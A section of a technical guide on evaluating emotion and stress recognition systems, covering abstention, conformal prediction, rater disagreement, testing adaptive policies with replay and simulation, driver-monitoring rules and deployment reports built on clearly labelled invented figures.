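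| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 800 (80%) | 80 (10%) |

With abstention, the model halves its error and still answers 80% of the clips, but 150 of the 200 unanswered clips come from speakers with the rare accent. The model answers only a quarter of these speakers' clips, and those answers are wrong more than three times as often as its answers for other speakers. A separate threshold for this group could lower the group's error but would leave even more of its clips unanswered, so adding training data from these speakers is the better remedy.

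Abstaining when confidence is low also can't help someone about whom the model is confidently wrong. In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) trained a random forest on WESAD. It was 93.0% accurate on average but missed all 21 of one participant's stress windows.

### Detecting unusual input

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data, regardless of the model's answer. The filter for noise without speech works this way. This approach works only if the inputs the model gets wrong also look unusual, so it fails when new people produce signals that look ordinary but mean something different from what they meant in the training data.

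Farahani and colleagues built such a detector for wristbands. It learns how a person's skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature vary together when the person is calm, and withholds windows in which this pattern changes. It withheld only three of the participant's 21 stress windows, and the classifier missed the other 18. The table gives the false alarms that remain when each method withholds the same share of windows.

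| Data | No abstention | Pattern detector | Low confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 29 | 27 | 25 | 29 |
| Stress-Predict | 94 | 92 | 71 | 87 |

On Stress-Predict, withholding windows at random removed more false alarms than the detector did. Real stress also changes the pattern, so a detector that was too sensitive to such changes would withhold the windows the product needs.

Inoshita and Ueno used disagreement between five networks trained with different random seeds. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the emotions, and they define

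disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the five predictions

If two networks each output 50% "angry" and 50% "happy", both predict a mixed expression and their disagreement is zero. If one outputs 100% "angry" and the other 100% "happy", the average prediction is the same but the disagreement is at its highest. The method assumes that networks trained on the same data will make different mistakes on unfamiliar input. This assumption fails if they all rely on the same misleading cue.

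At the highest severity, disagreement separated damaged faces from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a single network's confidence, but it did worse than confidence on covered faces. On RAF-DB, disagreement scored 0.538, close to chance, although accuracy there was only about 71%. Inoshita and Ueno call the low score desirable because RAF-DB differs only mildly from the training data, but a team relying on disagreement would get little warning of the extra errors.

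They also wanted to reject damaged faces while keeping clean but ambiguous ones. When the system rejected 70% of the damaged faces, it kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 9.8% using a single network's confidence. They present this as 1.8 times better, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept about 30% of the ambiguous faces. Both methods evidently reject ambiguous clean faces more readily than damaged ones.

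Plain confidence is a strong baseline for the simpler goal of making fewer errors. In this experiment it had a lower area under the risk–coverage curve than disagreement did, 0.073 against 0.086. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) reported a similar result for a multimodal model tested on new speakers. The model was overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.20, but abstaining still reduced errors, and its confidence ranked errors better than the entropy of its predictions over valence and arousal.

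*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports better results on IEMOCAP, with an ECE of 0.042 and an area of 0.071. A five-model ensemble matched its calibration but needed five times as much computation. On another corpus, average uncertainty was 0.086 after fusion, compared with 0.176 for text, the most certain single input. Dempster–Shafer fusion normally treats its inputs as independent evidence. Voice and transcript come from the same microphone, so noise can affect both, and their agreement could then make the model wrongly certain. A tester can check this by comparing the fused confidence with and without noise in the recording.

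### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of emotions that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method needs a labelled calibration set and works with any classifier:

1. For each calibration clip, subtract the probability of the correct emotion from 1. A high score means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the scores. With n clips and a permitted risk of r, take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − r), rounded up. For 99 clips and a 10% risk, this is the 90th smallest.
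3. For a new clip, keep every emotion whose own score is no higher than that.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every emotion with a probability of at least 0.15. When a model gives four emotions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee assumes that calibration clips and new clips are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. It doesn't require the model to be good or calibrated. Noise breaks the assumption because it lowers the probability the model gives the correct emotion in new clips, while the cut-off is still the one set on clean clips. If the cut-off is 0.15 and noise pushes that probability below it in a quarter of clips, coverage falls from 90% to 75%. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so it would still be met if coverage were 96% for 800 clips with common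 accents and 66% for the other 200.

Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, trained five small networks on IEMOCAP and also tested them on TESS, a corpus of two actresses speaking fixed sentences. When they calibrated on IEMOCAP and tested on TESS, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell below its target. When they calibrated on TESS, coverage recovered, but at a 10% risk level two of the networks returned all four emotions for every clip. A test should report average set size alongside coverage, because a set of all four emotions always includes the correct one but doesn't help identify it.

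They also propose a method for shifted data, which compares each new clip with five calibration clips and rules out an emotion once that emotion's evidence score reaches 1 divided by the permitted risk. By their formula, the score can't exceed 6 with five calibration clips, but a 10% risk requires a score of 10. The method therefore never rules out an emotion at that risk level, so it meets its coverage target without giving any information. It also updates its score using the true emotion after every prediction, and that label is rarely available in a product.

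Another repair is to first estimate which known group or setting a case comes from. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves that coverage then holds if the classifier making this estimate is well calibrated. This method could suit an app that has calibration data for quiet rooms, streets and cars, but it offers no protection in a setting the data doesn't cover.

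### When the raters disagree

Measuring calibration against a single label can reward a model for being more certain than human raters are. Suppose ten raters hear each of 100 clean clips, and for every clip six choose anger and four choose neutral. The majority label is always anger. One model answers "angry" with confidence 1.0, and another with confidence 0.6.

| Model's confidence in anger | ECE against the majority label | ECE against a randomly chosen rater |
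|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Both columns are valid. The first measures how well the model predicts the outcome of a vote, and the second measures how well it predicts one listener's vote. The second is usually more relevant for a product that responds to one person, although neither shows what the speaker felt. A team with access to the individual votes should report both. If the labels are as weak as the nurses' stress reports, the team can't interpret either result.

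Models are often highly confident even where human raters would hesitate. *UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal language models on undamaged emotion data. On speech, Qwen3-Omni was right 46.8% of the time with an ECE of 45.5%, so its average confidence was around 92% if it was overconfident throughout. Across all six task types, it was slightly more accurate than the older Qwen2.5-Omni (61.4% against 59.2%) but had a worse ECE (29.6% against 19.9%). An upgrade that improves accuracy can therefore make an existing confidence threshold unsafe.

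Training a network on the raters' votes themselves helps it identify ambiguous faces but not damaged ones. In Inoshita and Ueno's experiment, a network trained this way achieved an AUROC of 0.910 at picking out the faces on which raters disagreed most, slightly better than the five-network ensemble. It scored 0.526, almost chance, at telling damaged faces from clean ones.

The test set also has to contain the clips without a majority label, which researchers often drop. A confidence threshold chosen without them will be too low in use. If the votes are available, the team can put the dropped clips back and count how often the model's confidence on them exceeds the threshold.

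## Testing a policy that acts on the recognised emotion

An adaptive policy is a rule or learned controller that changes what a system does according to the recognised emotion. In the stress app, the policy decides when to offer a breathing exercise. Improving the recogniser doesn't always improve the product. In *Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation*, Novak, Hass and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier study of their own in which body signals raised classification accuracy but didn't improve users' experience. They distinguish classification accuracy (how often the system recognises the right state) from adaptation accuracy (how often it takes the right action). A system can correctly recognise a high workload and still offer too little help.

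### How an action changes the next reading

The app and its wearer form a loop:

1. The wearer is in some true state, such as calm or stressed.
2. The sensors record signals that depend partly on that state.
3. The recogniser turns the signals into an estimate.
4. The policy uses the estimate to choose an action.
5. The wearer responds, which changes the true state and the next signals.

A test of the recogniser covers only steps 2 and 3, but step 5 can make one error lead to another. If a needless offer annoys a calm wearer, the next reading may look like stress and trigger a second offer. If noise causes two needless offers a day and each needless offer has a 0.3 probability of leading to another, the expected total is 2 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.9 a day, which exceeds the limit of two in the app's test plan.

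An action can also change the signal more than it changes the feeling. Slow breathing makes the heart rate rise and fall more with each breath, and a recogniser may classify the extra variability as calm. A team that uses the same recogniser to measure the benefit of a breathing exercise may only be measuring how people breathe. The wearer's own rating of how they feel is a better outcome measure.

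### False alarms over a working day

Suppose the app checks every 64-second window of an eight-hour working day instead of deciding every ten minutes, and that 45 of the day's 450 windows are stressful.

| | Undamaged signals | Damaged signals |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Stressful windows detected, of 45 | 36 | 27 |
| False alarms, from 405 calm windows | about 41 | about 101 |
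| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 21% |

Even on undamaged signals, more than half of the recogniser's alarms are false, although it classifies 89% of all windows correctly, so an app that made an offer at every alarm would be unusable.

A common remedy is to wait for three positive windows in a row and make one offer per run. A loose strap or a brisk walk usually affects several windows in succession, so three false alarms in a row are more likely than the 0.1³, or one in a thousand, that independent errors would give. The next table compares independent errors with errors where each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, which produces runs averaging five windows.

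| False-alarm rate | Needless offers a day, independent errors | Needless offers a day, errors in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 13 |

The app stays well under its limit on undamaged signals when errors are independent, but makes more than twice the permitted number of offers when errors occur at the same rate but in runs.

The rule also affects how well the app detects real stress. If the 45 stressful windows form three episodes of 15 windows, and each window is missed independently of the others, the app detects 99% of episodes on undamaged signals and 85% on damaged ones. It takes at least 3.2 minutes to detect an episode. However, misses also come in runs, and a strap that is loose for a whole episode can make the app miss it entirely.

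Another remedy is to block further offers for an hour after each one. This limits interruptions, but a needless offer at 10:00 then blocks a useful one at 10:30. A test that counts only the offers made would not detect the useful ones that were blocked.

### Measures for the policy

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions per hour | Needless or unsuitable actions divided by hours of use |
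| Missed need | Share of stressful episodes with no offer within a set time, such as five minutes |
| Switching | Changes of action per hour |
| Recovery time | Time from the return of a lost signal until the policy acts as it would have without the loss |
| Regret | Benefit of the best possible actions minus the benefit of the actions taken |

Switching matters most for systems that act continuously, such as a game that adjusts its difficulty. A player may tolerate a level that is slightly too hard more easily than one that changes every minute.

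Regret puts different kinds of error on one scale, but the team has to decide how heavily to weight each kind. Suppose a useful offer scores 3 points, a needless one scores −1, and making no offer scores 0. On a day with three stressful episodes, a perfect policy scores 9.

| Policy | Useful offers | Needless offers | Score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App, undamaged signals | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
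| App, damaged signals | 2 | 13 | −7 | 16 |
| Never make an offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The app does more harm than good on damaged signals, so it should stop making offers when it detects the damage. This conclusion depends on the chosen values. If a useful offer were worth 10 points, the app would score 7 on damaged signals and would still be worth running. The team should ask users about these values and recalculate regret over a plausible range.

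### Replaying damaged recordings

The cheapest test runs damaged recordings through both the recogniser and the policy:

1. Take continuous recordings of whole days and damage them as the test plan specifies.
2. Run them through the system in time order, with all its timers and waiting rules switched on.
3. Record every estimate and action, with its time.
4. Compare the actions with the labels and with the actions on the undamaged recording.

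Short clips won't work here, because the policy's next action depends on what happened minutes earlier.

Replay can show that part of a policy almost never runs. Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, gave 38 people who wanted to quit smoking a chest strap and two wrist sensors. An app was meant to send them short mindfulness exercises or motivational messages at various times, including when they felt strong negative emotion. The detector was too strict, and participants completed only six surveys after it detected such emotion. A mismatch in how the wrist sensors reported their orientation also prevented the app from detecting most smoking. The researchers had tested the app extensively beforehand, but counting how often each rule fired on ordinary days might still have revealed both faults.

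Replay can't show how a user would have responded to a different action. Suppose the app originally made no offer at 10:00, but makes one when the damaged recording is replayed. The rest of the recording comes from someone who never received that offer, so it doesn't show whether they would have calmed down, become annoyed or turned the app off. Similarly, if a tutoring system mistakes concentration for confusion and gives a hint, the log can't show whether the student would have solved the problem alone.

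### Learning from random choices in the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have worked, using the log of an old one. The old policy must have made some choices at random and recorded their probabilities. If r is the outcome after each decision, then

estimated value = average of [(new policy's probability of the logged action / old policy's probability of it) × r]

Suppose a pilot app chose at random, with equal probability, whether to make an offer at each of 200 moments. The table uses invented numbers to show the average fall in the wearer's stress rating over the next half hour.

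| Recogniser's confidence in stress | With an offer | Without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| High (100 moments) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Low (100 moments) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A new policy would make offers only when confidence is high. Its choice matches the logged action at about half the moments, and each of these gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The estimated value is (50 × 2 × 1.0 + 50 × 2 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.65. Always making an offer would give 0.55, and never making one would give 0.45.

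The team can also give the new policy a damaged copy of each signal while keeping the logged outcome. This is valid for damage added afterwards, because the wearer's response depended on the offer and not on what the recogniser received later. It fills part of the gap left by replay, but only for the effect of one decision at a time. For a sequence of ten decisions, only about one sequence in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches, and each match has a weight of 1,024, so a few days with unusually good or bad outcomes would determine the result.

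Known probabilities also help to measure how often a policy misses people who need support. In *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations*, Neupane, Saha and colleagues (2024) ran a 100-day study with 122 people whose smartwatches scored changes in their pulse for likely stress. The app asked about all events in the top 5% of scores and some of the others, including low-scoring ones. It sent 35,981 prompts and received 26,732 ratings. Participants logged 11,222 stressors, or 42% of the number of ratings, but this isn't the detector's hit rate because the app was more likely to ask about high-scoring events.

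Weighting the answers corrects for this. The next table uses the study's sampling rates and invented shares of stressful events, for every 100 events.

| Score | Events | Prompts | Share stressful | Stressful, prompted events | Stressful, all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5 | 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Next 20% | 20 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 10 |
| Middle 50% | 50 | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 15 |
| Lowest 25% | 25 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
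| All | 100 | 31 | | 13.5 | 31 |

Among the prompted events, 44% are stressful, but the true share is 31%. A policy that responded only to the top quarter of scores would miss 17.5 of the 31 stressful events in every 100 events. A team that never asks about low-scoring moments can't discover this. The correction assumes that people who ignore prompts are like those who answer, which is doubtful if stressed people are too busy to reply.

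### Injecting errors at a chosen rate

A team can also skip the recogniser and feed the policy correct estimates with deliberate errors added. This shows how many errors the policy can tolerate, and so how accurate the recogniser has to be. The tester sets separate rates for false alarms and misses, and uses the replay logs to decide how long a typical run of errors should last.

The app makes an offer after three positive windows in a row. To stay within the limit of two needless offers a day, the recogniser can have a false-alarm rate of about 18% if its errors are independent, but only about 4% if they come in runs averaging five windows. A team that tested with independent errors when the real ones come in runs could therefore accept a recogniser with more than four times the acceptable false-alarm rate.

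Novak's group has also used error injection with people, in three experiments. Participants say whether they want a task to become easier or harder, and the computer follows their wish a fixed share of the time. In the first study, an online game from 2014, satisfaction with the adaptation rose with accuracy but enjoyment of the game did not. More than 40% of players dropped out, many more of them at low accuracy, so those who remained were probably more tolerant.

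For *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy* (2017), McCrea, Geršak and Novak told 80 players that a game was adapting to their brain activity. Accuracy correlated with enjoyment (r = 0.46) and satisfaction (r = 0.56). The researchers tentatively suggest that 70% to 80% accuracy is acceptable for games. They also report that most players noticed when two accuracies differed by 16.7 percentage points, although Novak and colleagues later wrote that players couldn't reliably tell 83.3% from 100%.

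In the 2023 experiment, Novak and colleagues gave 112 students a more serious task: tracking a moving target, watching gauges and following spoken instructions, all at once. The students wore sham sensors for three 11-minute rounds. Accuracy started at between 50% and 80% and rose by 10 points in each round. The table gives the average change for each 10-point rise.

| Measure | Scale | Change | 95% interval |
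|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 6 to 60 | +1.3 | 0.35 to 2.20 |
| Effort and importance | 2 to 14 | +0.40 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| Feeling of competence | 2 to 14 | +0.48 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Enjoyment | 2 to 14 | No clear change | |
| Pressure | 2 to 14 | No clear change | |

Novak and colleagues present these changes as a better user experience, but a higher workload isn't obviously an improvement. Most students wanted harder tasks, which a more accurate system gave them, so the researchers can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of difficulty. Accuracy also rose in every round, so practice may explain some of the gain in competence. Students liked each system more than the one before, but their ratings didn't clearly depend on whether they had started at 50% or 80% accuracy. This suggests they were judging the order or the improvement more than the accuracy itself.

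The errors were also spread out. At 80% accuracy, the computer did the wrong thing after the third and seventh minutes, and at 70% or above it never made two mistakes in a row. Real faults would produce longer runs of mistakes. A useful follow-up would give two groups the same number of errors, scattered in one group and consecutive in the other.

Some recognition errors do more damage than others, because a wrong estimate can still produce an acceptable action. In *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010), 133 people watched videos of a robot whose response fitted the user's emotion, was neutral or didn't fit. Trust fell when the response didn't fit. But when the situation was bad, people rated the robot's empathic abilities higher if it responded as though things were going well, perhaps because this looked like encouragement. The participants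 only watched, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to their own robot's mistakes.

The opposite design fixes the emotion and varies the response. *Improving driver emotions with affective strategies* made 30 drivers sad and 30 angry before a simulated drive, then compared coloured lighting, a visual notification, a voice assistant and an empathic voice assistant. The results favoured the empathic voice assistant. This kind of experiment shows which response is worth using when the car recognises the emotion correctly. The team still has to test how the same voice affects a driver the car has wrongly judged to be angry.

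### Simulated users

A simulated user is a small program that responds to actions, so a policy can face thousands of days without bothering anyone. Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, simulated people who receive messages encouraging them to walk. At each of up to 50 decisions, the policy sends nothing, a general message, or a message meant for either a stressed or an unstressed person. The simulated user follows these rules:

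- A message that matches the true state adds 200 steps, and a general one adds 50. A mismatched one adds none.
- Habituation rises by 0.05 with every message and reduces the benefit of messages by the same proportion. It shrinks by 10% whenever the policy sends nothing.
- The risk of giving up rises by 0.4 after a mismatched message and shrinks by 10% after a general or matching one. When it reaches 1, the user abandons the app.

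The researchers trained policies with DQN, which learns how much each action is worth in each state, and with REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly. When the policies received only the most likely state, those trained with either method lost about half their reward at an error rate of 40%.

Giving the policy the recogniser's probability instead of the emotion it recognised helped a lot at moderate error rates. The table shows the gain in steps per simulated user.

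| Recogniser's error rate | Gain, DQN | Gain, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 |
| 27% | 518 | 220 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 |
| 41% | 51 | −26 |

At 17% error, the REINFORCE policy given the probabilities mostly sent nothing when they were close to even. At 41%, the probabilities contained too little information for the gain to be distinguishable from zero. These probabilities were perfectly calibrated because the simulation calculated them from the true noise level. A real recogniser whose confidence stays at 90% in noise would help its policy less, so the tester should repeat the simulation with the recogniser's actual confidence errors.

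A real product can't observe a user's habituation or risk of giving up. When Karine and colleagues hid both, DQN's total fell from about 3,000 steps to 1,500 even with perfect stress detection, while REINFORCE lost little. But REINFORCE needed 15,000 training episodes, far more than any real user could supply. The researchers describe their results as upper bounds.

The simulation draws the user's stress and the recogniser's errors independently at every decision. Under its rules, however, consecutive errors can do more harm than the same number spread out. If a policy sends a tailored message every time and gets decisions 10, 25 and 40 wrong, the risk of giving up peaks at about 0.5 and the user stays. If it gets decisions 10, 11 and 12 wrong, the risk reaches 1 and the user leaves. The error rate is 6% of the 50 planned decisions in both cases. A tester can add realistic runs of errors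 with the generator used for error injection.

Data from real people can make simulated users less arbitrary. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* fitted a separate model to each of 45 smokers from three days of sensor data. In every model, a simulated period of stress raised the odds of smoking, either soon after it began or with a delay. In about half of the models, the odds then fell sharply. A simulation based on the average person would miss these differences in timing, and a prompt timed for one smoker could come too late for another.

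Some policies keep learning during use, and noise can bias what they learn. If half of the moments labelled "stress" are really calm, the policy will underestimate how much an offer helps someone who is stressed. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (2023) presents an algorithm that corrects for this. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero even though the policy receives only a noisy version of the true state. The correction requires an estimate of the size of the noise, which often comes from earlier studies. If the noise in use is greater than in those studies, the correction will be too weak, so the simulation should include that case.

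A simulation cannot reveal a reaction that its designer left out. The team should vary every uncertain rule over a plausible range and check whether the same policy still performs better. If the ranking changes, only data from real users can show which policy is better.

### Old estimates, lost sensors and fallback actions

An estimate can be correct when the recogniser makes it and wrong when the policy uses it. Suppose stressful episodes last 16 minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that a stressed wearer has been stressed without a break since the last reading is

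exp(−minutes since the reading / 16)

This is 73% after five minutes and 15% after half an hour. Every estimate therefore needs a time stamp and an expiry time. The tester checks these by freezing the recogniser's output at "stressed" and measuring how long the app keeps acting on it.

Five faults cover most of what can go wrong at this stage:

- The estimate freezes but the app still receives it.
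- One sensor stops.
- Every sensor stops.
- The signal disappears and returns every 30 seconds.
- Old data arrives late, after newer data.

For each fault, the tester records what the policy does while the signal is lost and how long it takes to recover once the signal returns. With the rule of three positive windows, the app needs three complete windows after the return, which takes 3.2 to 4.3 minutes. A longer recovery would suggest that old data is still affecting its decisions.

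The fallback action is what the system does when it has no usable estimate. For the stress app, making no offer is sensible. Repeating the last action is riskier, because a frozen estimate would cause a stream of offers. The app could also ask how the wearer feels, but each question interrupts them again and counts towards the limit. If sensors fail more often when people are upset, making no offer will miss many who need help, so the team should also calculate missed need for the periods without a signal.

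It isn't safe for a driver-monitoring system to fail without warning, because the driver may believe it is still working. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets rules for this in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). The rules cover distraction, drowsiness and similar states rather than emotions such as anger. If dark sunglasses, a cap or a hand on the wheel stop the system from working, the car must notify the driver within ten seconds. A visual message must then stay on or reappear every ten minutes. The protocol also distinguishes a degraded system, which may have lost eye tracking but can still track the head, from one that has stopped working entirely.

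Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes how laboratories test driver-monitoring systems. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the driver blocks its view by gripping the top of the steering wheel for at least ten seconds. In the other tests, the driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. The laboratory then measures the car's response. For a long glance away from the road, for example, the warning must come within 0.2 seconds of the expected time.

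The required actions also limit the harm from false detections. When the car classifies a driver as distracted or impaired, it mainly makes its collision warning or automatic braking respond at least 0.2 seconds earlier, which does little harm if the driver was in fact attentive. After a distraction, the higher sensitivity must last for at least two seconds once the driver is attentive again, to prevent rapid switching. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP lets a car return to normal before the end of the journey if it can show that the driver is no longer impaired, a rule explicitly meant to cover false detections.

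### A limited trial

After these tests, a small trial can show how people respond to the actions. Comparing stress before and after each offer isn't enough, because stress that is high at the time of an offer tends to fall anyway. Neupane and colleagues describe a four-week experiment with 86 people in which the average stress rating fell from 2.16 to 1.82 on a five-point scale after a short exercise, but overall stress didn't fall significantly over the four weeks. The exercise may have had little to do with the drop in ratings.

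A micro-randomised trial solves this by randomising whether the app offers an intervention at each suitable moment. Each person has many moments with an offer and many without, and the difference in outcomes estimates the offer's effect. The trial also produces the random choices that off-policy evaluation needs. To test the timing, the team can compare offers at detected moments with offers at random ones. If random timing works equally well, the app doesn't need a recogniser to time its offers. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) used both kinds of timing and asked people to rate their stress before each exercise and ten minutes after it.

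Vinci and colleagues used this design in their two-week smoking study. In the final week, negative emotion averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after the app sent an exercise or message and 2.07 when it sent nothing. The study compared nine outcomes over three periods, and this difference was the only one of the 27 results that met the significance threshold of 0.014. If the tests were independent and the messages had no effect, there would still be about a 32% chance of at least one result meeting that threshold.

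The result is also too uncertain for a product decision. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a true difference of 0.09 four times out of five takes about 500 ratings with an offer and 500 without. The final week had 374 ratings in total, all from the 16 participants who wore the sensors for at least eight days and completed at least 60% of the exercises and messages, so the result may not apply to less committed users. Because the detector had failed, almost all the ratings came from moments classified as calm or smoke-free. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the messages help when negative emotion is strong, which was one of the main reasons for using sensors.

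The stress app's trial should record signal quality at every decision, so that the team can compare the effect of offers made when the signal is good with the effect of those made when it is poor. The trial can also switch off the microphone or camera at random for some decisions, since this puts the wearer at little risk. Wearers should be able to mark an offer as unnecessary with one tap. Similarly, Euro NCAP's test drivers note every irrelevant warning they get on public roads, such as a distraction alert while they are looking at the road.

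A short trial with volunteers will include few rare faults and can't show whether people tire of the offers after several months. The team should count everyone who stops using the app and record the errors they experienced beforehand, because results from only the people who remain will make the app look better than it is. The team should also set a stopping rule in advance, such as stopping offers to any wearer who marks more than two as needless on each of three consecutive days.

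## Reporting the results for a deployment decision

Whoever approves a release needs a short report that gives the decision, the evidence for it and the untested conditions. The full results can go in an appendix.

### A one-page report for the stress app

All the numbers in this example are invented. Brackets hold 95% intervals from redrawing whole people.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults wear the band by day, and the app offers a breathing exercise when it detects stress. Not for diagnosis, employers or schools |
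| People | Two groups of 70 adults, one week each; 12 people in each group were over 60 |
| Devices | One wristband model, four phone models |
| Labels | Wearers' diaries of when stressful spells began and ended |
| Worst condition | Severe movement while walking outdoors |
| Worst group | Over-60s: recall 0.44 (0.32 to 0.56) on undamaged signals |
| Calibration | Undamaged signals: average confidence 0.84 when making an offer, 77% of offers right. Severe walking: confidence 0.81, 36% right |
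| Untested | Other wristbands, night shifts, languages other than English, heart medication, use beyond one week |
| Decision | **Restrict.** Release to 500 adults, with offers off while the strap is loose or the wearer is on the move |
| Reasons | Loose straps and walking break the limit of two needless offers a day. The restriction brings the average well below it. A missed spell leaves the wearer no worse off than without the app |

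The next table gives the first group's results at the levels that decided each verdict. The figures for needless offers are daily rates that assume the condition lasts all day.

| Condition | Recall | Needless offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged signals | 0.58 (0.53 to 0.63) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) | Pass |
| Contact lost for 30% of each window | Change −0.03 (−0.04 to −0.02) | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.9) | Pass |
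| Contact lost for 60% | Change −0.21, no limit set | 3.1 (2.7 to 3.5) | Fail |
| Talking at 10 dB | Change −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.02) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | Inconclusive |
| Dim room, 25% brightness | Change −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) | Pass |
| Phone in a pocket | 0.03 above wristband alone (0.01 to 0.05) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | Pass |
| Walking, severe | Change −0.25, no limit set | 4.6 (4.1 to 5.1) | Fail |

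The last table covers an ordinary week, with and without the restriction.

| Measure | Offers at any time | Restricted offers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all decisions | 100% | 81% |
| Coverage of stressed moments | 100% | 62% |
| Recall over all stressed moments | 0.47 (0.43 to 0.51) | 0.34 (0.30 to 0.38) |
| Needless offers a day | 2.0 (1.8 to 2.2) | 1.3 (1.2 to 1.4) |
| Stressful spells with no offer | 33% (29% to 37%) | 45% (41% to 49%) |
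| Wearers with at most two needless offers a day | 38 of 70 | 66 of 70 |

These figures come from the second group, because the first group's failures suggested the restriction.

The app has a recall of 0.58 on undamaged signals, but signals are undamaged for only a fifth of wearing time. Product descriptions for customers should use 0.34, the restricted app's recall over a whole week.

It is still uncertain whether the app meets the plan's requirement that nine in ten wearers get at most two needless offers a day. Of 70 wearers, 66 (94%) stayed within that limit, but the interval runs from 86% to 98%. With only 70 people, 68 would have had to stay within the limit for the whole interval to lie above 90%. If 94% of the first 500 customers stay within it, the interval will run from about 92% to 96%, entirely above the required 90%.

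The same results could justify a different decision for another use. If the system alerted a nurse to a patient in distress, a recall of 0.34 would be a reason not to deploy it.

### How summaries mislead

Retention is the score on damaged signals divided by the score on clean ones. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 retains 75%, and a model that falls from 0.60 to 0.54 retains 90%. The first model still scores higher in both conditions. Retention can help a developer find out what a disturbance does to one model, but a buyer choosing between models needs the scores themselves.

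Average accuracy depends on the assumed pattern of use. Suppose accuracy is 0.70 in quiet rooms, 0.55 in offices and 0.40 in the street. If wearers spend 70%, 20% and 10% of their time in these places, respectively, the average is 0.64, which doesn't show how low accuracy is in the street. For a courier who spends 80% of the day in the street and 10% in each of the other places, the average is about 0.45. An overall 10% of time in the street could also mean that every wearer spends a little time there or that one in ten spends the whole day there. The overall average is the same in both cases, but in the second, the same people get an accuracy of 0.40 all day.

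The same app can have different pass percentages depending on which checks the team counts. Suppose the stress app passes 18 of the 23 checks in its plan, or 78%. Leaving out the three walking checks, two of which it fails, raises this to 17 of 20, or 85%. Adding ten more brightness checks that it passes to the original 23 gives 28 of 33, also 85%.

The overall pass rate also depends on how a team combines the tests. The suite from Derington and colleagues has 54 correctness tests for arousal, 60 for dominance, 64 for valence and 160 for emotion categories. If a model passes 80% of the category tests and half of the tests in each of the other three groups, it passes 64% of all the tests, but the average of its four pass rates is 57.5%.

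The lowest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too low. If five groups have the same true recall and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, the lowest will fall about 0.07 below the true value on average. The over-60s in the example are 0.14 below the overall figure, so the gap may be real but smaller than it looks. Testing more people over 60 would give a more reliable estimate.

### What developers publish

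A model card is a short document about a model's intended use, test data and results, ideally broken down by group and condition. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and Derington and colleagues cite it as a way to tell stakeholders about a model's behaviour, robustness and biases. But a model card describes only the model, and a release decision also depends on the product's sensors, cut-off and policy. A speech model would have the same card whether it was used in a game or on a crisis line.

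Commercial developers often publish white papers. One example is audEERING's *What the voice reveals* (2026), which describes a speech product called devAIce. This report does not judge the product's quality. The paper is more informative than a single accuracy figure, but it leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know.

| Needed for a decision | Published |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the intended users | CCC of 0.75 for arousal, 0.65 for dominance and 0.64 for valence on podcasts; UAR for eight languages |
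| Accuracy on damaged sound | Share of predictions that stay the same |
| Differences between groups | Sex, accent, language and pitch tested; summary figures for sex and language |
| Uncertainty | No intervals in the evaluation section |
| Calibration and coverage | Neither in the evaluation section |
| Effects of acting on the output | None in the evaluation section; these depend on the buyer's product |

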